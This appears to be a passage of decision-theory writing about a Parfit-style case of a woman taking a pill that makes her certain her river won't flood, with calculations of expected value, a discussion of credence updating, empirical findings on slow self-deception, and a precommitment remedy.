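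The later self does know how she feels. How much this should matter beforehand depends on which theory of rationality is right, and Parfit discusses two in the same book as the robber. On the self-interest theory, a person should care equally about all the times in her life, so if calm is good for her, she should give weight now to being calm next winter. On the present-aim theory, she should do what best achieves her present aims, so calm counts only if she cares about it now. On both theories, she has to decide using the beliefs she has before taking the pill.

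Suppose also that, with probability *q*, the council will offer her a flood barrier at the end of winter. The barrier costs 1 and would prevent all the damage, so it is worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. After taking the pill she would refuse it, because she would see only the cost. The pill is therefore worth 2 − 3*q*, and she should take it only if *q* is less than two thirds. Parfit elsewhere separates what the facts give us reason to do from what it is rational to do. Given her belief, it would be rational for her to refuse the barrier, although the facts would give her a strong reason to accept it.

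A pill that left her slightly short of certainty would be much safer. If her credence that the river is safe were 0.99, she would still not buy the barrier, because she would expect a loss of only 0.4 from flooding. But a warning that was 20 times as likely if a flood was coming than if not would lower the odds of safety from 99:1 to 99:20, a credence of about 0.83, and she would then buy the barrier. If she were certain, no warning could change her mind, because conditionalisation never raises a credence of zero.

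Real self-deceivers can respond to evidence, but sometimes slowly. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* reports that some participants had the answers to a first test and scored well by cheating. They then predicted they would also do well on a second test, though they could see it came without answers. They did worse than they expected, but still overestimated their scores on the third test. Their predictions were about right only on the fourth. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, likewise found that people who had received answer hints expected higher scores on the next test than others did, but didn't achieve them. Correcting a belief this slowly does little harm on a test, but could be dangerous at a river, where there may be only one warning.

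The woman could ask her brother to buy the barrier if the council offers it. But once she has taken the pill, she may tell him not to waste the money. She would also refuse an antidote, because she would expect it to give her a false fear of floods. So before she takes the pill, she should give him the money and the authority to use it, on terms she can't cancel afterwards.
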